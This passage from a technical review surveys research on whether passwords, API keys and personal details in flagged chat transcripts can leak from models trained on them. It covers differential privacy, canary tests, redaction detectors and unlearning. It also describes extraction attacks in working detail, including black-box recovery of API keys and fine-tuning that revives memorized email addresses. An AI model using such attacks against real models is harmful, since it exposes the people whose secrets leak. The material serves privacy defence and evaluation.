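An attacker may still fail when the formula gives no limit. Carlini and colleagues trained models with one planted number and different amounts of noise. At ε = 89, where the bound is useless even for a single copy, the number's exposure was only 2.1 bits, compared with 31 without differential privacy. The bound often greatly overstates the risk from actual attacks, but an operator who relies on that gap has only experimental evidence and no guarantee.

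Deduplication restores the single-record bound if it leaves only one record that contains the secret. Removing identical records is easy, but that misses near-copies, such as a ticket and a summary of the same conversation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) planted ten versions of a passage in training data and measured how well a tester could tell that the passage had been there, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exact copies scored 0.90, and versions with about a third of their tokens replaced scored 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single copy.

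The team can search for copies of a password by matching the string itself, or its keyed fingerprint, instead of whole records. The same method would miss reworded copies of a diagnosis.

### Protection per user or per incident

The other solution is to change what counts as one record in the definition. Under user-level differential privacy, D and D′ differ by everything one user contributed. Seven copies of a code then count once if all seven belong to that user. During training, the program limits each user's combined gradient. According to *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), this approach also avoids the rapid growth of δ that comes from converting a per-record guarantee to a user-level one afterwards.

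The difficult part is deciding which person each record belongs to. If a reviewer writes the ticket, the software files it under the reviewer's name, and a family's conversations may mention one member's illness under five accounts. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines user-level protection for records that belong to several people. Its method selects a subset of the data in which each person is connected to a limited number of records, so it has to leave some records out.

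For flagged conversations, an operator could use the incident as the unit. The software would give the original conversation an incident number and copy that number to every summary, ticket and training example made from it. Training would then limit the combined effect of all records with the same number. This would cover the reviewer's ticket, but not a second conversation in which the user pasted the same password, unless someone linked the two.

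Protecting larger units requires more noise. Google Research's *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* describes user-level training as strictly harder than protecting single examples, with the problem getting worse as models grow. *How to DP-fy Your Data* estimates that fine-tuning a language model this way typically requires at least tens of thousands of units. If each incident is one unit, a queue of 2,000 incidents would be too small, even if it contained 50,000 records.

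### Secrets that are not random

The bound assumes that every value is equally likely, which is roughly true of a generated API key but not of a code chosen by a person. For other secrets, the bound replaces 1/N with the probability that the attacker's best guess would be right without the record. If 5% of people choose 123456, the bound at ε = 2 rises from 7 in a million to 37%, even for someone whose code is hard to guess. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) criticises earlier results for depending on the most likely value in this way, and instead calculates the starting probability for the particular attack.

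Private facts are often fairly easy to guess. If an attacker who knows someone's age and job could guess their diagnosis correctly 14% of the time, the simple bound at ε = 2 exceeds 100% even when the diagnosis appears in only one record. A more careful calculation may still limit the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, but that limit would be far above 7 in a million.

### Language models trained with differential privacy

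In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights, trained from the start with differential privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's announcement, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that many sequences contain. The announcement also says user-level protection would be better where data clearly belong to particular users.

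Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) states that repeated sequences count as separate units. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources the number was below three. The bound for a six-digit code stops giving any guarantee at seven copies.

The VaultGemma report found no memorization in a uniform sample of about a million training passages. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection. It completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary Gemma 2 2B. The researchers couldn't check how often the passages occurred in VaultGemma's training data, but the result is consistent with a privacy guarantee that covers one sequence at a time.

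The protection takes a lot of computing power. Averaging over more records reduces the effect of the noise in each step, so Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and 2,048 of its specialised chips. The resulting model is also weaker than an ordinary one of the same size.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, no differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
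| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google describes this performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap may come from Gemma 3's newer design and data, but the especially large gap on TriviaQA is expected, because training that prevents a model from storing a rare secret does the same for rare facts.

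In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured the same effect in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI, and checked the claims it then made on those topics. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the claims were correct, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The unit of privacy was a sequence of 512 tokens. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned none of the new facts. It made false claims in their place rather than leaving them out. A safety classifier relies more on general patterns than on rare facts and might lose less accuracy, but this experiment didn't test one.

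Developers can now fine-tune models this way with public tools. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, June 2026) presents a procedure for Google's Gemma models that uses JAX Privacy, the software library used to train VaultGemma. The library's documentation shows how to fine-tune a Gemma 3 model with four billion weights on 14,732 examples, with ε = 4 and δ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ for each example. For a six-digit code in one example, the full bound is about 7 in 100,000. If three examples contain the code, the bound rises to 22%, and with four it no longer sets any limit.

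A team can also train a generator on the flagged conversations with differential privacy and use it to write artificial conversations. The same guarantee covers any model trained only on the artificial conversations, and reviewers can read and label them freely. *How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends this partly because the team can then delete the generator or restrict access to it, which leaves an attacker only the artificial text to examine. The bound still depends on how many original records contained the secret.

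## Experiments on secrets in fine-tuning data

A team that fine-tunes a model without differential privacy has no guarantee about what the model can reveal, so it has to test the finished model. The usual test is to plant canaries in a chosen number of training records, fine-tune the model, then give it the text that came before each canary and check whether it produces the canary. Developers also test their own models this way, and Google planted canaries when it evaluated PaLM 2, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code*, a paper by OpenAI researchers on how reliable canary tests are.

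### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Before 2025, most experiments tested what models memorized from their original training on web pages or public code. They showed that larger models memorized more, repeated passages were easier to extract, and longer prompts taken from the original text recovered more of it. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) reviewed these findings and tested whether they also hold for fine-tuning.

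They fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2, a code-completion model, on 20,000 Java files. StarCoder2's developers had excluded files with these licences from its original training. Each model went through the files three times. The researchers then gave it 100 tokens from one of the files and counted a success if it wrote the next 50 exactly. They ran the same test on the models before fine-tuning, so the table gives two success rates for each model.

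| Times the passage occurs in the files | 3 billion weights, before and after | 7 billion weights, before and after | 15 billion weights, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 2.4%, 4.9% | 1.9%, 6.1% | 2.3%, 7.5% |
| Twice | 6.5%, 23.7% | 5.7%, 23.8% | 7.5%, 35.2% |
| Three times | 12.2%, 45.1% | 10.2%, 45.0% | 12.7%, 54.4% |
| More than three times | 26.3%, 63.1% | 24.9%, 57.8% | 30.0%, 60.9% |

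Fine-tuning raised the rate by at most 5 percentage points for passages that occurred once, but by 33 to 42 points for those that occurred three times. Longer prompts also raised the rate. For the most repeated passages, the largest model's rate rose from 61% with a 100-token prompt to 89% with a 250-token prompt.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data is easier to extract from smaller models, but their figures support this only for passages that occur more than three times. For passages that occur three times or fewer, fine-tuning raised the largest model's extraction rate the most.

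These rates are for code, much of which was boilerplate. Among passages that occurred three times, the largest model completed 69% of the licence notices but only 39% of the ordinary program logic. A password is less predictable than either. The extracted passages included names and email addresses, but the researchers did not give a separate rate for them.

### Recall and guessing

A model can complete up to 30% of the repeated passages in a file without being fine-tuned on it. Some passages may have been in its original training data despite the filtering, and Java programs contain many standard phrases. If researchers tested the model only after fine-tuning, they would attribute all of these completions to the fine-tuning data. One control is to run the same test on a model that has not trained on the records and count only the difference. Another is to make the secret random, so that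 a correct guess is practically impossible.

Marinelli and Eckhoff (2025), in *Leaking LoRa*, tested passwords without either safeguard. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together contain about 33,000.

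The two researchers mixed 200 passwords from RockYou, a widely used password list, into customer support messages and used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 1.3 billion weights on them. They recovered 37 of the passwords, or 18.5%. But they chose common passwords, such as 1234567890, some of which a model might write without having seen the messages. They also trained on the data 200 times over, deliberately overfitting the model to make it recall the passwords more easily. The experiment shows that LoRA can store passwords under extreme conditions, but 18.5% is a poor estimate of how many could be recovered after ordinary fine-tuning.

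The comparison with an untrained model matters even more for names. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. The task was to write a follow-up plan, so patients' and doctors' names appeared in the inputs but not in the target outputs. The researchers then gave the model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it wrote the name.

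Gemma 3 12B completed 51 names before fine-tuning and 40 afterwards. The hospital's records are private, so the 51 were probably guesses based on common names or clues in the prompt. Qwen3 1.7B completed 3 names before fine-tuning and 7 afterwards. When the researchers also supplied the first letter, Llama 3.2 1B went from 25 completed names to 91, but it produced only 15 different names both times, so the increase came from repeating the same few names more often.

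The number of times a name occurred in these records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorized them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the name's usefulness for the task matter more than repetition. Increasing LoRA's rank eightfold did not raise the total number of names extracted, though it did increase the number of different names.

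### API keys in models that return only text

An attacker who uses a commercial model through its API often sees the text it returns but not the probabilities behind it. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, tested what such an attacker can recover. They collected 100 keys for each of five online services, paired each key with a short program that used it, and fine-tuned three models on these pairs with LoRA. They had kept the keys private, and the keys were far too long to guess.

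The simplest attack asked the model to complete a program and took its most likely answer. The researchers' own method collected many answers, trained a second model on the plausible ones, and then searched that model, whose probabilities they could see. The table shows how many of 100 keys each method recovered, with StarCoder2 7B as the second model.

| Service the keys belong to | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, direct and with second model | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, direct and with second model | Llama 3 8B, direct and with second model |
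|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 55, 62 | 51, 56 | 59, 65 |
| DeepSeek | 50, 57 | 37, 45 | 48, 54 |
| OpenRouter | 28, 45 | 36, 39 | 44, 51 |
| Stripe (test keys) | 3, 5 | 16, 20 | 56, 60 |
| OpenAI | 4, 6 | 10, 13 | 14, 17 |

Direct questions alone recovered an average of 28 to 44 keys out of 100, so hiding the probabilities gave little protection. Key length may partly explain the differences between services, because one wrong character makes a key useless. If a model wrote each character correctly 98% of the time, it would complete a 35-character key about half the time, but a 108-character key only about once in nine attempts.

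The attacker also has to sort real keys from invented ones. In a test with slightly altered programs, about 24% of the plausible candidates for Google keys were real, compared with only about 2% for OpenAI keys. The attacker could check each candidate by trying it on the service, but a service that notices hundreds of failed logins could block the attempt.

Every training example in this experiment contained a key, whereas keys would be rare in a provider's ordinary training data. Zhao and colleagues also tried their method on three deployed models and obtained six keys, including one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They found all six in public code on GitHub and, for ethical reasons, did not test whether the keys worked. The models probably learned these keys from public code, so the result is not evidence that private conversations leak the same way.

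### Secrets that a model can copy

A flagged transcript often contains a secret twice, once in the text the model read and once in its reply. Many fine-tuning programs calculate the loss, the quantity that training lowers, only on the reply, so the model sees the rest of the transcript but doesn't learn to predict it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* shows that whether a secret counts toward the loss has a large effect on memorization.

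The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a model with about 20 billion weights, to sort bank customers' questions by topic. Sixty-four of the examples also required the model to state a customer's name and a four-digit reference code in its reply. The researchers trained one model with the code visible in the customer's message, and another with the code redacted from the message but left in the reply. They then tested both models with the code hidden.

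With visible codes, median exposure stayed below 1.2 even after the model had seen each example 64 times, about the level expected for codes it had never seen. With redacted codes, exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 after 16 appearances, so the true code typically ranked first among all 10,000. When the researchers put a different code in the message, the model trained on visible codes copied the new one every time. It had learned to copy a code from the message, which doesn't require storing any particular code.

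The engineer's conversation in the invented example resembles the visible version, because the agent's report repeats Tern-4471-quay from a log line it had just read. If a team trains only on the agent's replies, the model may store little of the password. But a filter that removes the password from the log line and misses it in the report would recreate the redacted version, in which the model memorized the code, so incomplete redaction could be worse than none. Training on the whole transcript removes this protection even without a filter, because the model must also predict the password where it first appears, with nothing to copy.

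Exposure also depended on where the codes appeared in the training data. When every training step was the same size, codes that appeared eight times in the last fifth of training reached the maximum exposure, while those in the first fifth reached 3.7. When the steps became smaller over time, as they do in many training programs, early codes reached 8.8 and late ones only 1.3. A test that plants all its canaries at the end could therefore badly misjudge the risk to records elsewhere in the data.

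### Sleeping Secrets

A model that no longer reveals a secret may still store it. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies whether later fine-tuning can make such a secret accessible again, even if the person doing the fine-tuning has none of the original data.

The researchers took 3,000 pairs of a person and an email address from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the bankrupt energy company. They trained six models with 100 million to 4 billion weights on the pairs. Further training on Wikipedia text then reduced the number of addresses the models could recall. The test covered 100 of the pairs.

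The attacker first had the model generate several possible addresses for each person. The attacker then kept the 50 answers to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, without knowing whether any were right, and fine-tuned the model on them with LoRA. For comparison, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 50 answers chosen at random from the same pool, and with 50 real pairs that were not among the 100 being tested.

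| Model | Recovered before the attack | After training on random answers | After training on the likeliest answers | After training on 50 real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23% | 39% | 40% | 46% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42% | 53% | 63% | 66% |
| GPT-2 Large | 55% | 60% | 72% | 77% |
| OPT 1.3B | 21% | 23% | 30% | 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52% | 57% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 50% | 53% | No matched test |

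The attack raised recovery by 6 to 21 points. Choosing the likeliest answers helped a lot on the larger GPT-2 models but hardly at all on Qwen3 1.7B. Repeating the whole attack on its own results did not consistently help.

These pairs are unusually easy to guess because the researchers derived each person's name from the address, so someone who knows the pattern can work out much of the address from the name. To measure guessing, they trained a second copy of GPT-2 Medium in the same way but without the 100 test pairs, and it produced 13% of the addresses. When they added the attack's trained LoRA matrices to both copies, recovery rose from 42% to 63% on the copy trained on the pairs and stayed at 13% on the other.

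The attack had therefore not simply taught the model to guess better. But the researchers trained the matrices on the first copy, and the matrices might have fitted the second copy less well for reasons unrelated to the pairs. Training new matrices on the second copy's own answers would have been a stricter test.

Another check ruled out the possibility that the attack had fed the correct addresses back to the model. The researchers generated answers for invented people, none of whom appeared in the original 3,000 pairs, and confirmed that the answers contained none of the tested addresses. Recovery still rose from 42% to 57% on GPT-2 Medium and from 55% to 69% on GPT-2 Large. Anyone who fine-tunes a released model on a similar task might unintentionally have the same effect.

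The effect almost disappeared for random strings. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues paired invented people with addresses made of 12 random characters. The model recalled 95% of the addresses at first, 1% after the Wikipedia training, and between 1% and 2% after the attack. Most API keys are also random, so later fine-tuning is unlikely to revive one that the model can no longer recall. But the model recalled nearly all the addresses before the Wikipedia training, so a model released without further training can reveal random secrets it has just learned.

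The attack also did little to recover real addresses outside the enron.com domain, raising recovery only from 46.0% to 46.7% in an earlier version of the experiment. It seems to depend on a pattern that many secrets share. Some private facts have such patterns. For example, a person's medication often suggests the diagnosis. Li and colleagues did not test such facts, but if they behave like the Enron addresses, later training would be more likely to bring back these facts, which nobody can revoke, than replaceable keys.

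### Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning

Many developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common version, an answer with score r gets the weight (r − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0.1, the first gets a weight of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. This training works on answers the model can already produce, at least occasionally.

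Fine-tuning can also make older secrets easier to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained three models on 1,052 factual questions, such as a little-known person's date of birth, none containing an email address. Before and after this training, they tested whether the models could supply the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, which the models had learned in their original training. Unlike Li and colleagues, they excluded addresses that follow a standard pattern based on the person's name.

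| Model | Addresses recovered by name, before and after | Real addresses listed without a name, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5%, 5.0% | 0, 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0%, 13.5% | 5, 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5%, 37.0% | 50, 83 |

As a control, the researchers also asked for the addresses of 100 invented employees, and recovery stayed at zero. This is limited evidence against guessing, because the invented addresses ended in arbitrary numbers that even a good guesser would have missed. The share of listed addresses that were real is stronger evidence. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was 82.0% before training and 82.2% afterwards, so the model listed more addresses without becoming more likely to invent them. The figures after training come from the checkpoint with the highest recovery, so the increase looks larger than it would at an average checkpoint.

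Scores on general knowledge questions stayed about the same and refusals changed only modestly, so a developer who checked only those before release would have missed the change. The experiment covers only email addresses from one company, Enron, whose emails have been public for years. A model would memorize a secret from a single flagged conversation much less firmly.

Data used in reinforcement learning seem less likely to persist than fine-tuning data. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment by Pappu and colleagues on code completion with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Models often retained what they had memorized in fine-tuning, but the researchers found minimal evidence that the models memorized data from reinforcement learning.

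However, the more recent *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that models can memorize wrong answers they wrote during reinforcement learning, especially to the hardest questions. The models recalled these answers about as well after another pass through the data. A common penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version reduced the effect by only about half a point on average. A model can therefore memorize text it writes during reinforcement learning, and an agent that practises on flagged conversations might write a password. But the experiment tested wrong answers, not secrets, and the result for visible codes suggests that copying a password may do little to make a model memorize it.

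### Classifiers trained on flagged conversations

Membership inference means working out from a classifier's scores whether a particular text was in its training data. Models often make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. A tester can therefore submit a text x with correct label y, calculate the loss −log p(y | x), and guess that x was in the training data if the loss is below some threshold. The first attack of this kind, by Shokri and colleagues, targeted classifiers.

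How reliable such a guess is depends on how likely it was to be true before the test. Suppose the threshold correctly identifies 60% of the texts that were in the training data and wrongly picks out 10% of those that weren't. If only one in a thousand submitted texts was in the data, more than 99% of the positive results would be wrong. But if the tester already thinks there is a 50% chance that a specific conversation was included, a positive result raises that chance to 86%.

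If a classifier is trained on flagged conversations, finding out that a conversation was in its training data reveals a private fact, that the conversation was flagged. An employer with a copy of an employee's chat might learn this without access to the review queue. Recovering an unknown password would be harder. The attacker would have to submit the conversation with each possible password and look for tiny differences in the score, and a classifier that has learned the general form of a password may score them all nearly the same. A provider can make both attacks harder by returning only "flagged" or "not flagged" instead of a score.

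Many text classifiers are language models that write a label, and they may be able to write other text too. One of Szep and colleagues' datasets contains about 30,000 synthetic financial texts, which the model had to sort into 52 categories. Although the model only had to write a category, fine-tuning increased the extraction of every type of personal information they tested in these texts. An outside user who sees only the category could not exploit this directly, but someone who stole the weights could prompt the model for names. Replacing the part of the model that writes text with one that outputs a score would prevent this, although the remaining weights might still contain traces of the data.

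### Unlearning and relearning

If a team discovers a secret in a model's weights, the surest remedy is to retrain the model without the affected records. Retraining is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which change an existing model to behave as if it had never trained on those records. A successful method has to suppress the secret, preserve the model's other abilities and keep working after further training.

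In the password experiment, Marinelli and Eckhoff edited the layer that seemed to respond most strongly to passwords. The number of passwords they could recover fell from 37 to 0, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of Wikipedia text fell from 40% to 10%. A gentler edit left 5 passwords recoverable and reduced accuracy to 32%. Extra training on Wikipedia text after the stronger edit raised accuracy only to 19%. The damage was clearly severe, although the accuracy figures are rough because they come from a handful of samples.

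Szep and colleagues compared less drastic methods. One, UnDial, lowers the probability of the tokens to be forgotten while changing the model's other predictions little. Another trains the model to prefer text in which names are masked. Both gave more consistent results than differential privacy when the researchers sampled many answers to each prompt. On the discharge summaries, however, differential privacy gave the largest reduction, more than 60%, in how often the models produced names from anywhere in the data. It also made the models harder to train and sometimes made them repeat themselves.

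The UnDial test used one group of names for unlearning and measured the result on another. A team might therefore be able to suppress names in general without listing every affected person. To erase a particular password, however, the team would normally need the password itself as a training example, not just a keyed fingerprint of it, so unlearning can require keeping a secret that would otherwise have been deleted.

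Later training can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how a model can recover apparently forgotten content after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not include it. A model retrained from scratch without the records should not recover the content this way, which suggests that unlearning had hidden it without removing it. The paper identifies similar syntax as the cause. This fits the results in *Sleeping Secrets*, where the attack worked with several English wordings of the question but not with a Chinese one.

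Li and colleagues also found a case in which later training had almost no effect. They applied negative preference optimization, an unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely, to GPT-2 Medium at two strengths. After unlearning, 71.0% of the addresses were still directly recoverable at the weaker setting and 32.0% at the stronger one. Their attack raised the first figure only to 71.3% and left the second unchanged.

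Classifiers can also keep traces after unlearning. In image classification, *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) found that models could still distinguish a person from others after unlearning was supposed to remove that person's identity. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few of the deleted examples did not restore the old accuracy, but an attack restored it by using the way the model still grouped those examples. A safety classifier for text might behave differently, but a test that checks only whether the old label has disappeared could miss information that remains in the model.

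### A secret that appears once

A password from one flagged conversation may appear only once among millions of records in a provider's fine-tuning data, and the model may then go through further training. None of these experiments measures whether someone could recover such a password from the finished model.

The closest available results suggest a small risk that depends heavily on the conditions. In the Java experiment, fine-tuning raised extraction of passages that occurred once by 2.5 to 5.2 points, but the models trained on the data three times, and the passages were much more predictable than a password. *Unmasking the Secret Code* includes a test in which the model saw each secret once. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on 10,000 examples, some of which required it to type a code that did not appear in the screenshot. After one appearance, median exposure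 was 4.1, so the true code typically ranked about 1,160th among 20,000 candidates. A code the model had never seen would rank around 10,000th.

This is a detectable trace, but far from extraction. Adding other canaries that appeared 8 or 16 times improved the median rank of the codes seen once to about 157th. In a separate test with emails, canaries that appeared twice left no detectable trace when all the canaries appeared twice, but did when others appeared up to 64 times. A training set made from flagged conversations could contain many secrets in similar sentences, with some secrets repeated, so a measurement on ordinary chats might underestimate the risk.

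A provider could measure this directly by planting single canaries in its fine-tuning data and calculating their exposure after every stage of training. An outsider could type made-up secrets into chats and question a later model about them. But unless the provider revealed which chats it had used, failing to recover the secrets would show nothing, since they might never have been in the training data.

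## Tests of redaction before storage

If a filter removes a password before anyone saves the conversation, the password can't reach a memory note, a review queue or a training set. Redaction means cutting a secret out of a text or replacing it with a marker. Finding the secret is harder than replacing it. Researchers measure detection by recall, the share of real secrets that a detector finds, and precision, the share of its finds that are real secrets.

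### Patterns and randomness scores

A search for known key formats, such as a set prefix followed by a set number of characters, is fast and predictable, but it finds only formats that somebody has written a pattern for. The invented password Tern-4471-quay follows no company's format. A pattern could match the word "password" followed by a value, but it would miss a sentence such as "Tern-4471-quay still works".

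NovaFabric is a program that records what agents do and redacts the recordings with a pattern scanner. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), the published list of what the scanner doesn't cover includes passwords, database connection strings, several cloud companies' keys and personal data in general. The program scans each recording again after redacting it, which can reveal a failed replacement. But a second scan with the same patterns can't find a password that the first had no pattern for. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) points out the same problem in tests of redaction: if the detector that cleaned a text also scores the result, the measured leakage will be close to zero whatever the detector missed.

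An earlier paper on the same recorder, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), reports a different testing mistake. A draft had claimed perfect recall, but only one test scenario contained a planted token, and the scanner left that token in place in all 10 runs. The token did not match any real key format, so the test could not show whether the scanner worked on real keys. The researchers withdrew the claim. They had full redaction tests for three of the 14 key formats the scanner supports.

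Patterns also match many harmless strings. For *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs* (2024), Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues ran 761 patterns over public GitHub issue reports, in which people describe software faults. Like agent transcripts, these reports mix ordinary sentences with logs and pasted commands. The researchers read about 54,000 matches and judged 5,881 to be real secrets. They report a precision of 6.8% for the patterns on their test set, although the make-up of that set implies a figure closer to 11%.

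The patterns also have a reported recall of 100%, but only because every string in the benchmark came from a pattern match. A manual check of 500 random reports found no secret that the patterns had missed. That result is still compatible with up to 0.6% of reports containing a missed secret, which is a lot when only 2% of reports in the later field test contained any secret.

Some scanners also measure how random a string looks, because a program usually generates keys at random. The usual score is entropy,

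H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c. Tern-4471-quay has 14 characters, two of which occur twice, so its entropy is 3.5 bits per character. The harmless phrase "backup-failure" also has 14 characters, two of which occur twice, and gets exactly the same score. A commit hash, the public code that identifies a saved version of a program, typically scores about 3.7. Entropy can therefore separate a long generated key from ordinary words, but it is a poor guide to passwords that people choose. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, adding an entropy threshold to the patterns raised precision only to 11.2%.

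*WildCode Revisited* (2025) tested a more elaborate version on real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers trained a classifier on 100,000 made-up strings, half of them realistic keys and half placeholders such as "insert_your_key". The classifier used 43 measurements of each string, and digit frequency and entropy were the most useful. It sorted 99.7% of new made-up strings correctly.

Pattern matching found 1,380 real conversations that seemed to contain a secret. The classifier discarded most of them as containing only placeholders and kept 209, of which 111 contained a real key, a precision of 53%. The other 98 were mistakes. There would have been only about three if the classifier had accepted placeholders as rarely as it did in the synthetic test. Recall is unknown because some of the discarded conversations may have contained real keys.

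### Models that use the surrounding words

A named-entity model uses context to label the names of people, places and organisations, so it can find names that aren't on any list. Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, used 100 synthetic résumés to compare such models with patterns. The patterns, plus a rule that removed the applicant's own name, caught 88.9% of the personal details but missed every referee's name. Three designs that added a named-entity model caught all the personal details. The fastest took about 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for a typical call to a language model.

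The perfect score probably wouldn't carry over to chats. All the résumés had the same layout, and together they used only five referees' names. The researchers also had to add a list of exceptions because the model mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name. In *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025), a fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.876 on real messages from the chat service Discord.

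A named-entity model also misses private facts with no name attached. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found that real chatbot conversations included detailed sexual preferences and drug habits, which a search for personal identifiers does not catch.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download and run on a laptop, looks for credentials as well as personal details. It assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as "person", "address" or "secret", or to none. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.5% recall and 75% precision for credentials in program code.

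These figures count tokens, not whole secrets. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.84 to 0.62 when the filter had to find exactly where each credential began and ended. A partial redaction may not protect a short password. If the filter removes only the digits from Tern-4471-quay, a thief has just 10,000 possibilities to try.

The filter also depends heavily on labels in the text. In invented sentences, it found 71% of secrets when a phrase such as "my password is" came first, 42% when the label came afterwards, and 36% when there was no label. Users often create this last case by pasting a bare password in reply to a question. Recall for personal details and secrets together was 96% in English but 72% to 82% in eleven other languages, even with the label first.

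Fine-tuning can make the filter more accurate. On a set of legal and medical questions, training it on a tenth of the available examples raised precision from 41% to 96% and recall from 80% to 96%. To fine-tune it for flagged transcripts, the team would need labelled examples. Using real secrets would mean keeping some of the text the team wanted to remove, so it would do better to plant invented secrets in copies of the transcripts.

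A general language model can also check whether a string that matches a pattern is a real secret. Ahmed and colleagues gave models each matched string and the 200 characters around it. GPT-4o, with a few examples in its instructions, reached 70% precision and 93% recall. Qwen-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, reached 95% precision and 94% recall after fine-tuning. This method still misses any secret that the patterns miss, because the model receives only the strings that match.

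The proportion of real secrets in a test also affects the score. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* reports an F1 of 0.985 for a fine-tuned judge, but half of its test strings were real secrets. In Ahmed and colleagues' field test, only 30 of 1,489 new reports contained a real secret. Their model found 26 of the 30 and wrongly flagged 25 other reports, so about half its alarms were false. With so few secrets, the model's true recall could be from about 70% to 95%.

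Scanners that perform well on code can also perform poorly on other material. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested several on 194 credentials exposed by web applications. Titus had a recall of 21%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 86%, but it had an advantage because it had helped to compile the list of credentials. *SecretSifter* (2026), which uses a closely related benchmark, acknowledges that the data come from one organisation and that outsiders can't repeat the test because the credentials are real.

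| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | GitHub issue reports | 6.8% | 100%, by construction |
| Patterns and entropy | GitHub issue reports | 11.2% | 97.5% |
| Patterns, then GPT-4o with examples | GitHub issue reports | 70.5% | 92.9% |
| Patterns, then fine-tuned Qwen-7B | GitHub issue reports | 94.8% | 94.1% |
| Ahmed and colleagues' field test | New GitHub issue reports | 51.0% | 86.7% |
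| Patterns, then a classifier | ChatGPT conversations | 53% | Not known |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter, by token | Program code | 75.0% | 96.5% |
| Titus | Web applications | 78.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Web applications | 84.7% | 85.6% |

### A million flagged transcripts

Suppose a provider runs a detector over 1,000,000 flagged transcripts, 2% of which contain a secret. The detector has 95% recall and wrongly redacts something in 1% of the clean transcripts. These figures are invented.

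| | Contains a secret | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector redacts | 19,000 | 9,800 | 28,800 |
| Detector leaves alone | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The provider still has 1,000 transcripts that contain a secret, and it has damaged 9,800 clean ones. The false-alarm rate is only 1%, but clean transcripts are so much more common that about a third of the redactions are mistakes. At the rates in Ahmed and colleagues' field test, about 2,700 secrets would remain and the detector would damage about 16,800 clean transcripts.

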